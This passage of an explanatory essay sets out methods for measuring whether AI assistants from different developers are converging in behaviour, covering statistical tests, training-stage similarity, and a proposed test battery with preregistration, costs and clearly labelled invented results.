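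Siblings also make a trend look more certain than it is. The map reports a one-sided p-value of at most 0.0011 for each encoder. The usual formula gives 0.0011 for a correlation of −0.52 if all 32 models are independent observations. But the eight Claude models probably share much of their data and training, so a single decision at Anthropic could affect all of them. Treating the 496 pairs formed by the 32 models as independent would exaggerate the evidence even more.

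A within-family test avoids treating models from the same family as independent. It compares each family's newer models with its older ones, using the same outside models as a reference, and counts how many families moved in the same direction. If the directions were random, all six families would move the same way about 3% of the time, and at least five of the six would do so about 22% of the time. With so few families, even five out of six is weak evidence of a trend. Parikh's version uses every release. It subtracts each family's average from its models' scores, correlates the remainders with release order, and then shuffles the order within each family 20,000 times to estimate how often chance would produce a correlation as strong.

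Researchers should also recalculate the trend with each family left out in turn, and publish all the results. If the trend disappears without one family, it may be specific to that developer's models. Leaving out the GPT family would show how much of the map's decline depends on GPT-2. Excluding only one family, chosen after seeing the data, is much less convincing, because almost any panel contains a family whose removal strengthens the trend.

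Even different families may not be independent. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that developers may share training data or use distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Two models that become more alike this way have converged, but they aren't two independent pieces of evidence for an industry-wide tendency.

### Where in training does similarity arise?

Open models let researchers look for similarity inside the training process. When Fortier and colleagues compared the stages of post-training, they found these average cosines between a model's responses to the same request:

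| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that the stages after fine-tuning add only a little similarity. This conclusion fits OLMo better than Tülu, where preference training added 0.09 to 0.10. Tülu's first figures are also close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found between responses with different ideas, so they may reflect little more than a shared topic and style. The requests that drew the most uniform answers mostly stayed the same, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 from one stage to the next.

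To see whether the preferences come from pretraining, Fortier and colleagues also tested three base models. They began the text with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant might, and let the model complete a metaphor. For time, Llama 3.1 8B chose a river in 87% of cases, while OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B chose a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but each had a different favourite for nostalgia. So models from different developers already share some preferences before post-training.

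The prompt affects which preference appears. When Fortier and colleagues first showed a base model three well-known metaphors, it compared time to a river in 82% of cases. With three less conventional examples, that fell to 27%, and no other image became dominant. Pretraining seems to supply several likely answers, and later training or prompting helps determine which one the model gives. This would explain how two developers could start from similar base models and end up with assistants that prefer different answers.

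*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during pretraining, and measured the probability each gave to words in ordinary sentences. In every model, these probabilities first tracked how common each word is, then how often it follows the word before it, and later how often it follows longer sequences. Together with the word's similarity in meaning to the preceding words, these frequencies explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions.

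Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 small models with three different architectures, or internal designs, on the same text in the same order. From the 80th training step onwards, the models' word probabilities had correlations of at least 0.93, even between architectures. This is good evidence that architecture makes little difference to these predictions when the data are identical, but it doesn't show how alike models trained on different data would be. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since any competent model will give "the" a higher probability than "hornbeam". Two models can also give nearly the same probabilities to most words but have different top choices for an open question.

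### What a battery can't show about causes

*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* includes a proof about when two models must behave alike. In simplified form, it says:

difference between the models ≤ difference between their targets + A's learning error + B's learning error

A model's target is the pattern of responses that its training pushes it towards. If two developers have similar targets and both models learn them well, the models must give similar responses, whatever their architectures. Low learning error alone isn't enough, because two models can each learn a different target perfectly. The proof also requires that training covered the kinds of prompt in the test.

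The proof describes one way convergence could happen. It doesn't show that convergence did happen this way, because nobody outside the companies can measure the targets of commercial models. A behavioural battery can't measure them either. If two rival models' agreement on value trade-offs rises from 50% to 65%, the developers may have used more of the same web text, trained on each other's outputs, hired raters with similar guidelines or written similar rules, any of which could produce the whole rise.

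A battery can provide evidence against some causes of a trend. For example, comparing published items with fresh ones can help rule out leaked prompts. Identifying a cause requires changing one part of training and holding the rest fixed. Fortier and colleagues did this when they added examples to the fine-tuning data, and Michaelov and colleagues did it when they changed only the architecture. A researcher could do the same with a full battery by training two open base models once on the same preference data and once on different preference data, then comparing how much their agreement rises in each case. The result might not apply to commercial models, because their developers may train them quite differently.

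## What would a complete battery look like?

The battery in this section is an illustration, and all of its results are invented. It tests whether assistants from different developers have become more alike in the two years to late 2026. Each of 30 models answers each of 400 items eight times, which produces 96,000 responses.

Many published benchmarks omit steps that a study of convergence needs. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Another problem was that 12.3% took all their items from datasets that happened to be readily available. They recommend stating what a test leaves out, sampling items to represent the whole subject, and measuring each part of the subject separately. This battery leaves out tool use, so its results would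 apply only to conversation.

### Thirty models and 400 items

The panel has 15 developers, each with one general-purpose model from late 2024 and one of the same tier from late 2026. That gives 105 pairs of rival models in each period. More models per developer would add pairs but little independent evidence.

Finding the older models may be the hardest part. The oldest Claude models named in Anthropic's price list, *Pricing*, are Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which date from 2025. Providers withdrew two of Schaeffer and colleagues' 15 models before the team had finished its checks. A developer can join this panel only if someone still serves its 2024 model or the developer published the weights. Even if a provider still serves the model, Parikh warns that it may no longer run it as it did when the model was new. The requirement also favours developers of open models, and the conclusion would cover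 only the 15 developers tested.

| Kind of item | Number | How the answers are compared |
|---|---|---|
| One-word choices | 60 | A program matches the words |
| Value trade-offs | 60 | A program matches the option: A, B or neither |
| Advice | 60 | LLM judges label the recommendation |
| Refusals | 60 | LLM judges label full help, partial help or refusal |
| Pressure | 80 | LLM judges label the final recommendation |
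| Disagreement-seeking | 40 | A program matches the option |
| Right-answer | 40 | A program checks the answer |

The first four rows are the 240 ordinary-behaviour items, which get the most space because the main question is about ordinary use. Style can be measured from the advice responses, so it needs no separate items. If the change in agreement between 2024 and 2026 varies across items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average change has a margin of error of about 5 points with 60 items and about 9 points with 20.

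The scoring needs a good estimate of how often each model agrees with itself, and eight samples per item provide 28 pairs of repeated answers for each model on that item. By the earlier variance calculation, more items with fewer samples each would be more precise, but writing and checking an item takes far more work than running it.

The pressure items are 40 situations from the advice set, each in two versions with four user messages per version. In one version, the user argues three times for a particular option. The user argues for one option in half of the situations and for the other option in the rest. In the control version, the user asks the model three times to go over the question again.

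To find the disagreement-seeking items, the researcher tries 1,000 candidate prompts on the whole panel. The researcher then selects the 20 that most divide the 2024 models and the 20 that most divide the 2026 models, and tests those prompts again with fresh samples.

The right-answer items are anchors for detecting changes in ability, so they are hard enough that the models miss about half. Forty items are too few to study shared errors, but running them at the start and end of data collection can reveal that a provider has changed a model in between. The preregistration checklist in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) includes similar "gold-probe items" to detect drift when language models label text. The judges here should likewise relabel a few responses with known labels every day.

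Bean and colleagues advise holding some items back, so the researcher publishes half the items of each kind with the results and keeps the other half private for the next round. If the researcher also publishes a cryptographic hash of the private half, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, outsiders can later confirm that the private items haven't changed.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

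Raw agreement on one-word choices can't be compared directly with raw agreement on style. The battery therefore uses a rescaled similarity:

rescaled similarity = (observed − null) ÷ (same-model repeat − null)

Suppose that two models' responses have a similarity of 0.78, that the null is 0.70, and that repeated responses from the same model have an average similarity of 0.86. The rescaled similarity is (0.78 − 0.70) ÷ (0.86 − 0.70) = 0.50, so the two models are halfway between the null and the similarity of two runs of one model. The excess similarity used earlier would be only 0.27, because the top of its scale is perfect similarity, which even repeated responses from one model rarely reach.

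This scale fails when the two reference values are very close together. If the null were 0.84, an observed similarity of 0.85 would also give 0.50, but an error of 0.01 in the observed similarity could change the result to 0 or 1. In the first example, the same error would change it by only 0.06.

Embeddings come close to this problem in practice. The figures cited earlier from Schaeffer and colleagues were 0.805 for one model's repeated metaphors and 0.703 or 0.723 for different ideas. With these as references, an observed similarity of 0.75 would rescale to 0.46 if the null is 0.703 and to 0.33 if it is 0.723. The figures come from different prompts, so this is only a rough guide, but it is a good reason to base the main scores on matching words and labels. When the gap between the references is below 0.10, the researcher should publish the raw figures without rescaling them.

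The score can also rise because models have become less consistent. If the same-model figure in the first example fell from 0.86 to 0.80, the rescaled similarity would rise from 0.50 to 0.80, even though the two models would be no more alike. Readers therefore need to see all three inputs. The researcher should also average the inputs across pairs before dividing, because otherwise a few pairs with tiny denominators could dominate the result.

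### What to fix before collecting data

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows why this matters by simulating an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to sway an estimate. She varied six choices, such as the model family and the treatment of outliers, to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion.

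Vaccaro discusses an objection from Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that low cost makes it easier to try many versions and report only one. Her reply is convincing here, because rerunning all 60 value trade-offs in a new wording would cost only about $40. This battery would fix the following choices:

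| Choice | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Main figure | The average rescaled similarity for one-word choices, value trade-offs, advice, refusals and style, each weighted 20% |
| Style measure | The share of five features that match: length band, lists, headings, stock opening and stock closing |
| Null | Agreement between people who answer the same 240 items under the same length limits |
| Invalid replies | One retry with the same settings, then exclusion; a refusal counts as an answer |
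| Excluded models | If over 10% of a model's replies are invalid, both of its developer's models are left out |
| Judges | Three exact model versions and their full instructions; the label needs two votes, or a person decides |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval from repeatedly resampling the developers and the items |
| Meaningful rise | An increase of at least 0.10, an interval entirely above zero, and a rise in observed similarity |
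| General convergence | A meaningful rise in the main figure and in at least four of the five behaviours |
| Evidence against convergence | An interval for the main figure that lies entirely below 0.10 |

The last row matters because a wide interval that includes zero is inconclusive. The data count against convergence only if they rule out a rise of 0.10. That threshold is a judgement, and another researcher could reasonably choose a different one, provided they did so in advance.

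The plan should also contain every prompt in full, the exact model versions and a history of the pilot tests. Vaccaro asks for this history because someone could try many prompts and then register the one that worked. Pilot tests should use models outside the panel. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the software checks the model version after every call and stops the run if that version isn't the registered one. If the researchers later find a flaw in a registered criterion, they don't edit the original file.

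None of this stops a researcher from secretly testing prompts on models that already exist. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering a study and then running it on the next eligible model released. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on two tasks with no real effect to find. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. The method therefore helps, but about a quarter of the false effects also appeared on the next model.

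A convergence study can use the same idea by repeating the battery on each developer's next eligible release and reporting those results separately. The study has to define "eligible" precisely enough for an outsider to apply the definition, for example by naming the model lines and a price range. Testing new releases can't protect the older half of the panel, because those models have been available for two years.

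### What it would cost

Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Sol. This estimate assumes those prices for all 30 models, with reasoning switched off.

| Items | Responses | Input tokens each | Output tokens each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 57,600 | 150 | 250 | $161 |
| Pressure | 19,200 | 2,400 | 1,200 | $323 |
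| Disagreement-seeking and right-answer | 19,200 | 150 | 100 | $25 |
| Total | 96,000 | | | $509 |

A pressure conversation counts as one response, but it contains four replies of 300 tokens each, and the researcher pays to resend the earlier turns each time. The search for disagreement-seeking items adds 120,000 replies of about ten tokens each, which cost $48 in total.

Three small judge models can label the 48,000 advice, refusal and pressure responses for about $80, assuming 1,500 input tokens and 50 output tokens per label. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna would cost about $8 each. Gemini 3.8 Flash would account for most of the rest, at the prices in Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026).

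People cost much more than models. Sixty people could each answer 40 of the ordinary items, giving ten answers per item. At three minutes per answer and $20 an hour, that comes to $2,400. Paying two people to label 300 responses each, to check the judges, adds $400. The total is about $3,400, not counting the time to write the items.

The model costs could easily be higher. If every model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the main run would cost about $1,540 more. At the price of GPT-6 Astra, which is five times Sol's, the main run and the search would together cost about $2,800 instead of $557. The costs could also be lower, because Anthropic and Google halve their prices for batched requests.

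### An invented set of results

Every number in the next two tables is invented. To keep the first table short, the same-model figures are identical in both years.

| Behaviour | Null (people) | Same-model repeat | Observed, 2024 | Observed, 2026 | Rescaled, 2024 | Rescaled, 2026 | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word choices | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 (−0.14 to 0.14) |
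| Value trade-offs | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.09) |
| Advice | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 (0.05 to 0.35) |
| Refusals | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 (−0.09 to 0.19) |
| Style | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.80 | +0.45 (0.31 to 0.59) |
| Main figure | | | | | 0.45 | 0.58 | +0.13 (0.05 to 0.21) |

The other items have their own table, with raw scores:

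| Items | 2024 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Advice after unpressured repeats, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Advice after three pushes, agreement | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Prompts chosen to divide the 2024 models, agreement | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Prompts chosen to divide the 2026 models, agreement | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Right-answer items, share correct | 0.48 | 0.71 |

These results would support this conclusion: "Between late 2024 and late 2026, assistants from these 15 developers became more alike in style and in the advice they gave before any pushback. Their choices between values did not become meaningfully more alike. The results for one-word choices and refusals were inconclusive. After users pushed back, the newer models agreed with each other on advice roughly as often as people do without pressure."

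The main figure rose by 0.13, and its interval is above zero, but style accounts for 0.09 of that rise. Only two of the five behaviours rose meaningfully, and the plan required four to conclude that AI assistants are converging in general. The data weakly suggest that the models' values moved further apart, though someone who saw only the main figure might think they had moved closer together.

Agreement on advice rose from 0.70 to 0.78, but it fell to 0.51 after three pushes, so two users who argue with different assistants could well end up with different recommendations.

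### Why the disagreement-seeking items stay separate

The two sets of disagreement-seeking prompts show how selection can create a trend. On the prompts chosen to divide the 2024 models, agreement rises from 0.35 among those models to 0.52 among the 2026 models. A researcher who had searched only with the older models would have reported this 17-point rise, which looks like convergence. On the prompts chosen to divide the 2026 models, agreement falls from 0.51 to 0.36. The trends differ because each group agrees least on the prompts selected to divide it. It is fairer to compare each group on the prompts chosen to divide the other, where agreement barely changes (0.51 for the 2024 models and 0.52 for the 2026 models).

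The researcher should never average the disagreement-seeking items into the main figure, because their scores depend on how extensive the search for them was. Suppose raw agreement is 0.70 on the 240 ordinary items and 0.35 on the 40 disagreement-seeking ones. The average across all 280 is 0.65. If a longer search found 40 prompts with agreement of only 0.10, the average would fall to 0.61, even though the models had not changed.

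### A version for one researcher

A single researcher with a few hundred dollars could test 12 models, an older and a newer one from each of six developers. The smaller battery has 50 one-word choices and 50 value trade-offs. Each trade-off also has two longer versions, one in which the user disagrees once and one in which the user asks the model to reconsider. That makes 200 items, and sampling each model four times per item gives 9,600 responses.

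A program can score every answer, so there are no judges to pay or check. At the prices above, running the models costs about $7, or about $150 if they all write 1,000 tokens of reasoning per reply. The rest of the money is best spent on human participants. If 20 people answer the 100 basic items at 20 seconds each, the human null costs about $220, for a total below $400. The researcher can still register the plan on a site such as AsPredicted, for which Thomas and colleagues provide a template.

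This version leaves out advice, refusals and style, and with six developers it could detect only a large and consistent trend. A rise in similarity would be evidence that these developers' models are converging in word choice and value trade-offs, but not that assistants in general are. The saved responses could also be used in later comparisons.
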